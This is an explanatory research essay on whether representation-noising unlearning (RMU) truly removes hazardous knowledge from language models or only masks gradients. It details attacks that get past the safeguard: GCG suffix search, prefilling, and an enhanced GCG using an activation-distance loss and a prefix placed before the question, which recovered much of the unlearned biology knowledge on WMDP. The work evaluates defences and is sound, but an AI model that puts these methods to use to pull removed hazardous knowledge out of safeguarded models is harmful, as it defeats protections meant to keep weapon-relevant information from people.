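# Is the adversarial robustness of unlearned language models an artifact of gradient masking?

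## Unlearning by noise, and what it means for gradients to be masked

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. The field began with privacy law and the deletion of personal data. Large language models gave it a second use, removing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. One family of methods, representation-noising unlearning, fine-tunes the model to change its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The activations become something like noise when the text touches the unwanted topic and stay roughly the same otherwise. The best-known of these methods is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

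RMU withstood a standard attack that relies on gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the gradients of RMU models, which give an attacker almost no useful information. Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, has found this pattern before. A series of defences made the gradients uninformative without fixing the underlying weakness, and attacks that searched in a different way then broke them. The robustness of unlearned models may have the same cause, but attacks can also fail for other reasons, including that the knowledge really is gone.

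Much of the case for unlearning depends on whether its robustness is an artifact of gradient masking. Chatbots mostly guard dangerous knowledge by refusing to share it, and a jailbreak (an input that gets round the refusal) can then bring it out. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a stronger safeguard because a jailbroken model would no longer have the knowledge. If the knowledge is still in the weights and only one kind of search fails to reach it, that advantage lasts until someone writes another kind of search. Li and colleagues wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it from the model". *BLADE* (2026), which presents a different unlearning method, still counts a low success rate for gradient-guided attack strings among its evidence of robustness, and also reports that performance degrades once an attacker can fine-tune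 the model on the forgotten data.

### What RMU does to a model

RMU needs a forget set, which is text representing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text representing everything the model should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers that their test questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they took passages from the code-hosting site GitHub and had a language model filter them for relevance. They also collected ordinary biology and computing texts as retain sets, but found that RMU worked better when the retained text was quite unlike the forgotten text, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

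To measure the result, they built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous facts, rather than the facts themselves, and dropped whatever experts flagged as sensitive. RMU does not train on the questions, so it has to generalise to them from the forget set alone.

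The training loss has two terms:

L = E‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here f is a text from the forget set and r is a text from the retain set. h gives the activations at a chosen layer l of the model in training, and h₀ gives the activations at the same layer of an untouched copy of the original model. E is the average over texts. The vector u has length one and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target vector.

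The first term is therefore the squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and the single point c·u. Training shrinks it by moving the activations on all hazardous text, regardless of topic, towards that point. The second term is the squared distance between the new and old activations on harmless text, and the weight α determines how strongly training penalizes that distance. Li and colleagues used values of α between 350 and 1,600, so the penalty was heavy.

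Only layer l and the two layers before it change. Later layers keep their old weights, but on hazardous text they now receive inputs unlike anything from their training. The length of those inputs seems to matter more than their direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the growth in the activations' length, and that a random direction worked just as well. Dang and colleagues found that the top-ranked next token tends to have a lower score in an RMU model than in the original, so the model produces its words with little confidence, and often they make no sense.

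On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. On the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. RMU also affected introductory knowledge, as Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Chemistry, which Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn, stayed at 45.8%. These scores measure how the models answer under normal questioning. They don't show whether the later layers, whose weights are unchanged, could still use the right activations if they received them.

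RepNoise, a method related to RMU, pushes activations on harmful text towards random Gaussian noise across many layers, whereas RMU pushes them towards one fixed vector in one layer. It is intended mainly for models with public weights, to make it hard to fine-tune the harmful ability back in.

### How an attacker looks for the right input

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be the scores of the possible next tokens or just the finished text. Spoiled gradients hinder a white-box attacker who uses them, but *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that they make no difference to a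 black-box attacker, who has no access to them.

The attack that RMU withstood is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They built it to defeat refusals. It adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's question and improves the string one replacement at a time:

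1. The attacker fixes a target string, a few words with which the answer should begin. Usually it is a phrase of agreement that repeats the request. The loss is −log p(target | question and added string), so a low loss means that the model would probably open its answer that way.
2. For each position in the added string, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. Tokens are discrete, so the computation treats each one as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient then holds one number for every possible replacement, a linear estimate of how the swap would change the loss.
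3. The replacements with the most promising estimates form a shortlist for each position.
4. Because the estimates are rough, the attacker draws candidates at random from the shortlists, runs the model forward on each to get its true loss, and keeps the best. Then the cycle starts again.

GCG uses the gradient only to propose token replacements, then uses forward passes to choose among them. If the gradients became meaningless, GCG would be reduced to trying arbitrary replacements, which is much slower but would still pick up any that happened to lower the loss. The forward passes would become useless too only if the loss hardly changed whichever token was tried. This matters for RMU because, if activations were nearly the same for every hazardous input, the loss would hardly change and its gradient would be close to zero.

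The target string stands in for what the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer but decided against it, partly because a question has many acceptable answers and partly because they wanted one string that would work on many questions. They relied instead on the observation that a model that has begun to agree tends to continue. This worked very well against refusals. On Vicuna, an open chat model, GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Unlearned models pose a different difficulty, because they may agree to answer but have no usable activations to answer with.

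### Gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), who used it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that build a model without useful gradients. Their example was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar stored example. Its output jumps from one label to another, so an attacker has no slope to follow. They argued that such a model is still sensitive in certain directions and that an attacker can find these by other means. They trained a substitute model on the target's outputs, computed adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to the target. Defensive distillation, then one of the two defences with the most empirical success, resisted a simple gradient attack that used its own gradients but failed against the same attack run through a substitute.

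Their results for adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples, show how this comparison can distinguish hidden weakness from real robustness. After training with small perturbations, attacks from the model's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time and attacks from the substitute 38.54%, so the model's own gradients were evidently less useful to an attacker. After training with perturbations twice as large, attacks of the same strength as before succeeded 0.91% and 1.31% of the time, respectively. Using the substitute made little difference there, as one would expect if the model had become harder to fool.

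*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that a small change to a network can mask its gradient. The example puts a staircase function h in front of a network g that small perturbations easily fool. The result is f(x) = g(h(x)), where h rounds its input up to the next of k evenly spaced levels. With 255 levels per unit, h only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so f behaves almost exactly like g and remains easy to fool. But h is flat between its steps, so the gradient of f is zero almost everywhere, and a test that samples gradients, such as the CLEVER score Goodfellow was criticising, will rate f as extremely robust. Goodfellow defines masking broadly, to include gradients that are tiny, point the wrong way or are too noisy to use. He also points out that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the perturbation an attacker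 needs, while a security guarantee requires a lower bound, which a failed attack does not provide.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. This excludes networks that learn to break gradient descent during training. The paper identifies three types of obfuscated gradients, each with its own remedy.

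- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defence contains an operation without a derivative or is numerically unstable. Goodfellow's staircase belongs here. The attacker runs the defence as it is in the forward direction and puts a smooth approximation in its place when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. A single draw misleads the attacker, who therefore averages the gradient over many draws.
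- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, for instance when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. Here a change of variables helps, so that the attacker optimises in a space where the gradients stay usable.

JPEG compression is a good example of the first type, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains it in detail. Compression involves rounding, so no gradient passes through it, and a defender might hope that it also removes small adversarial changes to an image. But a compressed image is nearly identical to the original, so an attacker can compute the gradient as though the compression step did nothing, and the attack works again.

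To see how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not formally proved. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the conditions set in each defence's own paper, the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The six, without added adversarial training, kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training and showed no sign of obfuscated gradients. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy, so a defence can be weak even when its gradients are not masked. The paper also lists five signs of masked gradients.

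RMU does not fit any of the three types neatly. An RMU model is as differentiable as the original, contains no randomness at run time and has no extra layers. If its gradients do vanish on hazardous text, it is because training has made the activations at layer l nearly independent of the input. That would still count as obfuscation by design, since the forget term of the loss trains those activations toward a constant.

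### Four explanations for a failed attack

If GCG gets nothing useful out of an unlearned model, one possible explanation is that the gradients are masked, meaning that some input would bring the knowledge out but the gradients don't help find it. It is easy to forget that the definition requires such an input to exist. If no input could bring the knowledge out, flat gradients would be accurate, and the model would be robust in the ordinary sense. Measuring small gradients on an RMU model is therefore not enough to establish masking, because someone also has to find a working input by another method.

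Objective mismatch is a different failure, in which the attack optimises a quantity that does not track success. The gradients may be accurate and the search may reach a low loss without the attacker getting an answer. GCG is vulnerable to this because it targets only the opening of a reply, and the usual scoring method does not check for an answer either. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the output contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. This is a fair proxy for a model that refuses, but a model unlearned by noise could produce the target phrase, avoid everything on the list and continue in gibberish.

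A search can also be too weak to exploit good gradients and a good objective. The clearest evidence comes from the original GCG experiments, which compared GCG with an older method, AutoPrompt. Both use the same kind of gradient, but at each step AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. When the goal was to make Vicuna output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. Someone testing Vicuna with only AutoPrompt would have mistaken most of that difference for robustness.

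Later attacks may outperform GCG, as GCG outperformed AutoPrompt. Nasr and colleagues adapted and scaled up several attacks against twelve defences for language models, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They count generic GCG runs with a small computing budget among the flawed ways to test a defence, and they call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable in general. Those twelve defences guard against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in data, so the result is not direct evidence about unlearning, but it does make any single failed GCG run weaker evidence of robustness. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG can break a model with 20 billion parameters, though less easily than smaller ones, and that its strings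 still transfer poorly between models, so a failed transfer attack is also weak evidence of robustness.

The last explanation is erasure, meaning that the weights no longer contain the knowledge and an attack could make the model produce it only by supplying it. This is the goal of unlearning, but a model can score well on ordinary tests while falling far short of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that fine-tunes an unlearned model until its activations on the forget set resemble those of the original. The attack restored accuracy on held-out material nearly to its original level in models unlearned with gradient ascent, a simple method that trains the model to predict the forget texts badly. Gradient ascent had changed the outputs but left the internal representations almost intact. The attack restored much less accuracy when the unlearning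 method had altered the representations themselves.

The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect from a better attack:

| Explanation | What a better attack should show |
|---|---|
| Masked gradients | A search with the same goal succeeds once it takes its direction from somewhere else, such as gradient-free trials, another model or a repaired gradient. Longer runs of the old attack gain little. |
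| Objective mismatch | The same gradient search succeeds once it optimises something that tracks correct answers. A new search method with the old objective still fails. |
| Weak search | The same gradients and the same objective are enough, given more computation or a better optimiser. |
| Erasure | No change to the inputs or activations brings the knowledge back, and fine-tuning restores only what its own texts contain. |

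More than one of these can hold for the same model, and an experiment rarely isolates one of them. Erasure, for example, can be partial, with some facts gone and others still present but out of reach. An attacker who changes the objective also changes the gradients, so if the new attack succeeds, either change could be the reason. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example from image classifiers. Several iterative attacks on one network failed to reach full success even when they could alter the image without limit, which should guarantee success. One of them left 16% robustness. The paper attributes this to gradient masking under the particular loss function used, and leaves open whether those attacks would do better with another.

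The table does not cover the case where a model keeps the knowledge in its weights but no string of tokens can elicit it. Every attack on the input would then fail because there is no working input to find, but someone who corrected the activations directly could still recover the knowledge. Recovering facts this way shows that those facts were not erased, but it does not show that the gradients were hiding a working input.

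## The original test of RMU and the argument that its gradients vanish

The claim that RMU resists GCG comes from an experiment on two questions. Li and colleagues took one biology question and one cybersecurity question from WMDP and reworded them so that the ordinary Yi-34B model refused to answer. GCG needs a target several tokens long, so they dropped the four answer options and let the model reply in its own words. They then used GCG to search for a string to add after the question, on both the ordinary model and the RMU version.

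The attack succeeded on the ordinary model within 50 steps for both questions. The RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one data-centre GPU. Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative and describe the result as "a signal towards the resilience of RMU".

### What two questions can show

The runs on the ordinary model are a useful control because they rule out a bug in the attack and an impossible target. But the ordinary model still had its knowledge and only had to stop refusing, which is what Zou and colleagues built GCG to achieve. The RMU model has to answer from activations that training has pushed towards a constant. We can infer little from the attack's easy success on the ordinary model about how many steps it should need on the RMU model, so 2,500 may be more than enough or far too few.

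Two failures are also weak evidence of how often GCG fails. If GCG would succeed on a proportion p of WMDP questions, the chance that it fails on two random ones is (1 − p)². That chance is one in four when p is 50%, and it drops below 5% only when p is above about 78%. The test therefore rules out little more than a GCG that nearly always works. Both runs also used the same kind of target and put the string in the same place, so a flaw in either choice would have spoiled both runs.

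The biology reply opened with the first words of the target phrase and then broke down into repetition. GCG's loss depends only on the target phrase, so this reply counts as partial progress for the attack, although it is useless to an attacker. That fits objective mismatch better than masked gradients, since an attack with no usable signal should have made no progress. The evidence is weak, however, because the target phrase repeats the question, and a confused model might echo the question even without the attack. Li and colleagues had run the same test on an earlier version of their method, also for 2,500 steps, and neither reply contained the target phrase. One was a string of garbled characters and the other a run of ungrammatical fragments.

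They also looked for the knowledge inside the model with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations. They trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. But the probes use the activations that a hazardous question produces, which RMU turns into noise. They would also fail if the weights still held the answer but the noise kept the later layers from working it out.

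### The derivation

Dang and colleagues set out to explain why GCG had failed. They split the model into two functions: h, which covers the layers up to the steered layer l, and g, which covers the layers after it. If J is the attacker's loss, the attacker is trying to lower J(g(h(x))) by changing tokens in the input x. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a well-unlearned model, the activations at layer l are c·u + ε for every token of a hazardous text, where ε is a small random error.
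2. The vector c·u is a constant, chosen before training, so J(g(c·u)) is the same whichever tokens the attacker tries.
3. The input can therefore affect the loss only through ε. As unlearning becomes more accurate, ε tends to 0, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each token tends to 0 with it.
4. GCG relies on this gradient to find promising replacements, so it misjudges which ones would help.

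Dang and colleagues conclude that the attacker receives "unreliable, uninformative gradient signals", and they describe RMU as a defender that makes attacks harder. They count this as robustness, but Athalye and colleagues treated the same property in image classifiers as a reason to distrust a defence's reported robustness and to attack it by other means. Dang and colleagues say the results of the test on two questions "implicitly verify our analysis". But those are the results the analysis set out to explain, and the attack would also have failed if its objective had been mismatched, its search had been weak, or the knowledge had really been erased.

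The second step is sound, because u and c never change. The third moves too quickly from a small error to a small gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for token i is a product:

∂J/∂xᵢ = (∂J/∂h) · (∂ε/∂xᵢ)

The first factor is how sensitive the loss is to the activations at layer l, and the second is how fast the error ε changes with the token. For the gradient to vanish, ε has to be nearly constant as well as small. For example, the function 0.001·sin(1000t) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. The error in RMU models may vary much less sharply, but RMU's training loss penalises only the size of the error, and only on research papers and code, not on questions followed by an attacker's string.

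The first factor could even grow. Dang and colleagues say that a larger c could increase the gradient of the later layers when they use the same assumption to explain why RMU models produce words with little confidence. They don't return to this when they discuss GCG.

A deeper problem is that the derivation describes the gradient only at text the model already treats as hazardous. If the activations were exactly c·u for every string an attacker tried, no string could recover the knowledge, and the flat gradients would mask nothing. If some strings don't produce this noise, those are the ones an attacker wants, but the derivation doesn't cover them.

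Li and colleagues designed RMU for a setting where a company keeps its weights private. Attackers there have no access to gradients, so vanishing gradients would also make no difference. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only attackers who have the weights, and leave attacks without them to future work.

### Evidence about the gradients themselves

Dang and colleagues did not measure the gradients of an RMU model or run GCG on one. Their nearest measurement concerns the first factor in the product above. They averaged the layer-7 activations over a set of hazardous texts, added a fixed noise vector, and recorded the relative change in the output of each later layer. The change was largest in the early layers of ordinary models, but in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B it was smallest in layer 8, directly after the steered layer. This suggests that the later layers do damp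 small differences in their input. It does not show how much the activations themselves vary when an attacker changes a token, which is the second factor.

Dang's master's thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), repeats the derivation and adds a plot of GCG's loss during an attack on an RMU model. After 500 steps, the loss was still oscillating around its starting value. Dang takes this as verification that the attacker receives unreliable gradients.

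The plot is better evidence than the two gibberish replies because it shows that the attack failed to lower the loss it was minimizing. But it records losses, not gradients. If only the gradients had been bad and helpful replacements had been common, GCG's forward passes would have found some and the loss would have gradually fallen. Since it didn't, helpful single replacements must have been rare or their effects too small to add up. That could happen if the loss is flat around a working string that lies several replacements away, or if no working string exists.

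Dang and colleagues had written in the earlier paper that RMU erases undesirable knowledge, but in the thesis Dang argues that the model keeps the knowledge and behaves as if it did not have it. This fits an earlier experiment in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) restored the original biology score by removing a separate direction from the activations at each layer. Dang likens RMU to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. Words from the forget set are the trigger, and the noise is the behaviour. If so, one of those words in an otherwise harmless question should also make the model misbehave. Dang adds that this account explains why RMU is vulnerable to black-box attacks, a vulnerability that is hard to reconcile with calling the model robust.

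### Whether every token becomes noise

The first step of the derivation requires the noise to reach every token of a hazardous text. In support of this, Dang and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the activations on forget texts and the random direction u. When c was 5 or 10, the cosine was close to 1 for nearly all texts, so the two pointed almost the same way, but the alignment was weaker when c was 1 or 2.

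However, they define the activations of a text as the average over all its tokens, and their biology texts were up to 512 tokens long. In a text of that length, the first 20 tokens make up only 4% of the average, so the cosine would hardly change even if those tokens were entirely free of the noise. In a question of 40 tokens, they would make up half the average.

There is good reason to expect early tokens to escape. In these models, the activations at a token depend on that token and the ones before it, never on what follows. A hazardous text and a harmless one that begin with the same words therefore have identical activations until they diverge. RMU's training loss makes conflicting demands on those shared words, because the forget term pulls their activations towards c·u and the retain term holds them at their original value, h₀. Suppose that a shared opening is equally common in both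 sets and that training can place its activations anywhere. The loss is then lowest at a weighted average:

h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α)

When α is 1,200, the value Dang and colleagues used, the activations move less than a thousandth of the way from h₀ to c·u. The noise can dominate the activations only once the text contains something rare in harmless texts.

Łucki and colleagues describe RMU in much the same way, with noise that begins when the model detects hazardous context and persists through the tokens that follow. Tokens before the first hazardous one are not steered. The backdoor view in Dang's thesis implies a similar pattern, in which particular tokens trigger the noise.

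In the original test, Li and colleagues put the adversarial string after the question. The model has already computed the question's activations when it reaches the string, so the string can't change them. It could help only by making the tokens after it look harmless despite the question. Quite possibly no string in that position does this, in which case GCG would have failed there because it was searching in the wrong place, whatever the gradients were like. A string before the question can change how the model processes the hazardous words, so Łucki and colleagues moved it there. Their rebuilt attack, which still follows gradients, recovered much of the biology knowledge.

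The first step can fail in two other ways, one of which depends on the layer. With c at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that RMU works on Zephyr-7B when it steers a layer between 3 and 10 but has little effect from layer 11 onwards. In the deeper layers, the activations on hazardous text are already longer than c before training, and their length doesn't change during it. The activations never reach c·u, so the derivation does not apply. To correct this, they proposed Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original activations.

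The other concerns individual questions. Dang prints two sample replies from an RMU model, one to a WMDP question about growing bacteria and one to a question about settings for a JavaScript engine. Both are correct and in fluent English, although the model then invents further questions. Adaptive RMU answered the same two questions with gibberish. An RMU model that scores 28.8% gets some questions right by luck, but luck explains a correct letter more easily than fluent text, so the noise was probably weak or absent on both questions. Two replies are only an illustration, but an attacker's string may start from a question like these, where the model behaves much more normally than the assumption allows.

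### How GCG uses a small gradient

Even if the gradients on some hazardous question are tiny, the fourth step of the derivation, which infers that they mislead the attacker, still needs an argument. GCG uses the gradient only to rank token replacements, so if the noise shrinks every estimate by the same factor, the shortlist doesn't change.

A toy model makes this concrete. Let m be the margin by which a text exceeds the threshold at which the model treats it as hazardous, and let s be the weight of the noise in the activations, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing but noise). Connect the two by a steep S-shaped curve:

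s = σ(20m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

We also assume that the attacker's loss rises and falls with s. RMU contains no explicit threshold, and the steepness of 20 is arbitrary, but the curve is nearly flat well inside hazardous text, like the response Dang and colleagues describe.

At m = 0.5, the noise weight s is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.0009, compared with a slope of 5 at the threshold, where m = 0. Based on the slope at m = 0.5, lowering m by 1 would reduce s by only 0.0009. It would actually lower s to 0.00005, removing practically all the noise. The gradient underestimates the effect by a factor of about 1,100, so a text can have flat gradients even when a working input is close by.

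Suppose token replacement A lowers m by 0.1 and replacement B lowers it by 0.01. Their estimated effects on s are about 0.00009 and 0.000009 at m = 0.5, and 0.5 and 0.05 at m = 0. The ratio is 10 to 1 at both points, so GCG ranks A above B at both. This ranking is correct in exact arithmetic, since the forward passes give a slightly lower noise weight for A than for B, so the small gradient does not by itself cause GCG to misrank the replacements.

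Computers round numbers, though. Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Just below 1, its values are about 0.004 apart, so it stores any number between roughly 0.998 and 1 as exactly 1.

| Margin m | Noise weight s | Slope of s | s stored in bfloat16 | Slope computed from the stored s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0 |
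| 0.4 | 0.99966 | 0.0067 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9975 | 0.049 | 0.9961 | 0.078 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

If GCG starts at m = 0.5 and tries replacement A, the margin falls to 0.4, but the stored noise weight is 1 before and after. The forward pass therefore shows no improvement and gives the same result for A and B. Whether the gradient still helps depends on how the software computes it. The number format can hold a slope as small as 0.0009, so if the computation keeps enough precision, the shortlist still favours replacements like A. GCG then has no basis for choosing among the shortlisted replacements, but most of them move it towards the threshold. A second replacement of the same size brings the margin to 0.3, where the stored weight drops below 1 and the forward pass shows the improvement. If the software instead computes the slope as 20·s·(1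 − s) from the stored value of s, it gets exactly zero for every token, and both the shortlist and the choice from it are arbitrary.

Flatness therefore stops GCG when rounding removes the differences between replacements in both the gradients and the forward passes, and no single replacement is large enough to leave the flat region. The search then becomes random, and its loss fluctuates around the starting value, much as in the plot from Dang's thesis. Easy ways to test for this would be to run the same attack in higher precision, start it from a text closer to the threshold, or change several tokens at once.

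Even without rounding, small gradients can defeat GCG if other effects on the loss are larger. Suppose that some replacements lower the loss by 0.001 without affecting the noise, for instance by making one of the target words a little likelier amid the gibberish. At m = 0.5, the estimated benefit of replacement A through the noise is 0.00009, less than a tenth of that, so the shortlist fills up with replacements that do not affect the noise. At m = 0, the estimated benefit is 0.5, and replacement A ranks first. An attack that starts deep inside the flat region could keep lowering its loss slightly without ever approaching the threshold, and might well end with a reply that opens with the target's first words and then becomes repetitive.

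## A gradient attack rebuilt for RMU

Łucki and colleagues built an attack called enhanced GCG around a loss that directly measures RMU's noise, so the search can't progress by optimizing something else. With one added string, it raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. A gradient-based search can therefore reach much of the knowledge that RMU should have removed. It is less clear why this search succeeded where earlier ones failed, because enhanced GCG differs from standard GCG in several ways at once.

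### From a target string to the model's activations

The new loss came from work on refusals. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) found that GCG's loss can fall almost to zero even when the attack fails. For instance, Llama-2 would produce the target phrase and then refuse in the same sentence. The paper traced some of these failures to strings added to the prompt that already contained part of the target phrase, so the model only had to repeat it. The target's wording also matters more than it should. For one request, Llama-3-8B was about 500 million times more likely to begin its reply with "Here" than with "Sure", although either word could begin the same answer.

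To avoid these problems, Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned a copy of the model until it complied with harmful requests, then searched for a string that made the protected model behave like the copy. The search can compare the two models' output probabilities or their internal activations.

Łucki and colleagues needed no such copy, because the original Zephyr-7B still has the knowledge. They ran the original and the unlearned model on the same text, including the added string, and measured how far apart their activations were. In simplified form, the loss is

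D = average over tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

where h is the unlearned model's activations and h₀ the original's. This is the same quantity as the retain term in RMU's training loss. RMU's training changes the weights to keep the distance small on harmless text. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a string that makes the distance small on hazardous text as well.

Thompson and Sklar computed the reference activations once, on text without the added string. Łucki and colleagues recomputed them whenever the string changed and report that this worked much better. With recomputed activations, however, a low loss means only that the two models agree on the text with the string added. If the string makes the question hard to understand, the original model may be unable to answer it either.

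For RMU, Łucki and colleagues measured the distance in the layers that RMU had trained, and included the question's tokens as well as the answer's. They gave more weight to early tokens because the noise persists once it has begun. The loss in *FLRT* also has a term for the opening words of the reply. They do not report dropping it, so enhanced GCG may well add the new objective to the old one instead of replacing it.

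The new loss corrects the ranking of replacements in the toy model from the previous section. In that model, m was the margin by which a text exceeded the threshold for noise, and s was the weight of the noise. If the activations are a mixture of noise and the original activations in the proportions s and 1 − s, the distance D is proportional to s². At m = 0.5, replacement A, which lowers m by 0.1, has an estimated benefit of about 0.0002 on a scale where full noise counts as 1. Under the old loss, replacements that made a target word slightly more likely without reducing the noise had an estimated benefit of 0.001 and kept A off the shortlist. These replacements don't lower s, so A ranks above them under the new loss, even though the loss landscape is still almost flat. If rounding had erased the differences between replacements, this change to the loss would not restore them.

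Enhanced GCG also puts its string before the question, where it can act before the noise begins. Łucki and colleagues had compared the activations of successive tokens in a sample question at the last layer RMU trained. From the first piece of the word "virulence" onwards, the tokens' activations all had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. The activations of the 22 tokens before it were quite different from these, and there was no such break in the original model.

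### What one prefix recovered

Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model answered wrongly. They then put the same prefix in front of the benchmark's other questions. They counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a refusal or a garbled reply did not count against it.

They attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and, for comparison, four models they had trained themselves by applying two other methods to each of the two subjects. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) unlearns by lowering the probability of unwanted answers, and it damages the model less abruptly than gradient ascent does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to make one more likely relative to the other. Here it taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer,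 so the DPO models are the baseline for ordinary safety training.

| Subject and method | Before the attack | With the prefix | Original model | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 64.4% | 70% |
| Biology, NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 64.4% | 47% |
| Biology, DPO | 27.9% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 58% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 27.7% | 35.3% | 42.6% | 51% |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 32.7% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 43% |
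| Cybersecurity, DPO | 33.5% | 36.7% | 42.6% | 35% |

The biology result for RMU is hard to reconcile with erasure. A gain of 24 percentage points on 1,273 questions is about 305 more correct answers. The six questions used in the search could account for at most half a point, and a short prefix could not contain the answers to the rest, so the weights must have held that knowledge. The 10.5 points that the prefix did not recover are weaker evidence that anything was missing, since the same prefix had to work for every question and might have lowered the original model's score too. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions from the same model's activations, its biology score recovered fully.

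The cybersecurity gain is smaller, but the original model scored only 42.6% there, so the attack had less to recover. RMU's gain of 7.6 percentage points still exceeds the sampling error, which is about one point for 1,987 questions. Łucki and colleagues nevertheless treat cybersecurity as the more volatile of the two subjects and base their main conclusions on biology.

The attack produced at least 24 prefixes against RMU, which recovered different amounts of knowledge. If 53.9% is the best prefix's score, a typical run would do worse. That would affect estimates of how much effort an attacker needs, but one good prefix is enough to show that a working input exists.

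RMU began with about the same biology score as NPO and DPO and ended with the highest, so under this attack it protected the knowledge less well than training the model to refuse. The comparison is not quite fair to RMU, because Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack to its noise but made no similar adjustments for the other two methods. The NPO and DPO models for biology had also lost more general ability, which a prefix probably can't restore. Their MMLU scores were 52.1% and 49.7%, against 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

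The attack requires more access than RMU's designers had in mind. The attacker needs the weights of the unlearned model and either the original model or a close substitute, which Łucki and colleagues show they can make by fine-tuning. Someone with the original model already has the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, so they would gain nothing from the attack. It is more useful as a test of what the unlearned weights still contain.

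### Giving the model its target string

Łucki and colleagues also ran a test that is more directly relevant to standard GCG. They gave the RMU model a hazardous question and the beginning of a correct answer, then let it continue. This technique, called prefilling, often defeats refusals. The RMU model continued with gibberish, and giving it more of the answer did not help.

Standard GCG's loss is lowest when the model is certain to produce the target string. Prefilling skips the search and puts a string of that kind directly into the reply. If the model then produces gibberish, even a GCG search with perfect gradients and unlimited time could have ended with a useless answer. That result would establish objective mismatch without using any gradients.

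This result is unsurprising because noise from the question carries over into the supplied answer. The answer is also about the hazardous topic, so it too can trigger noise in the early layers.

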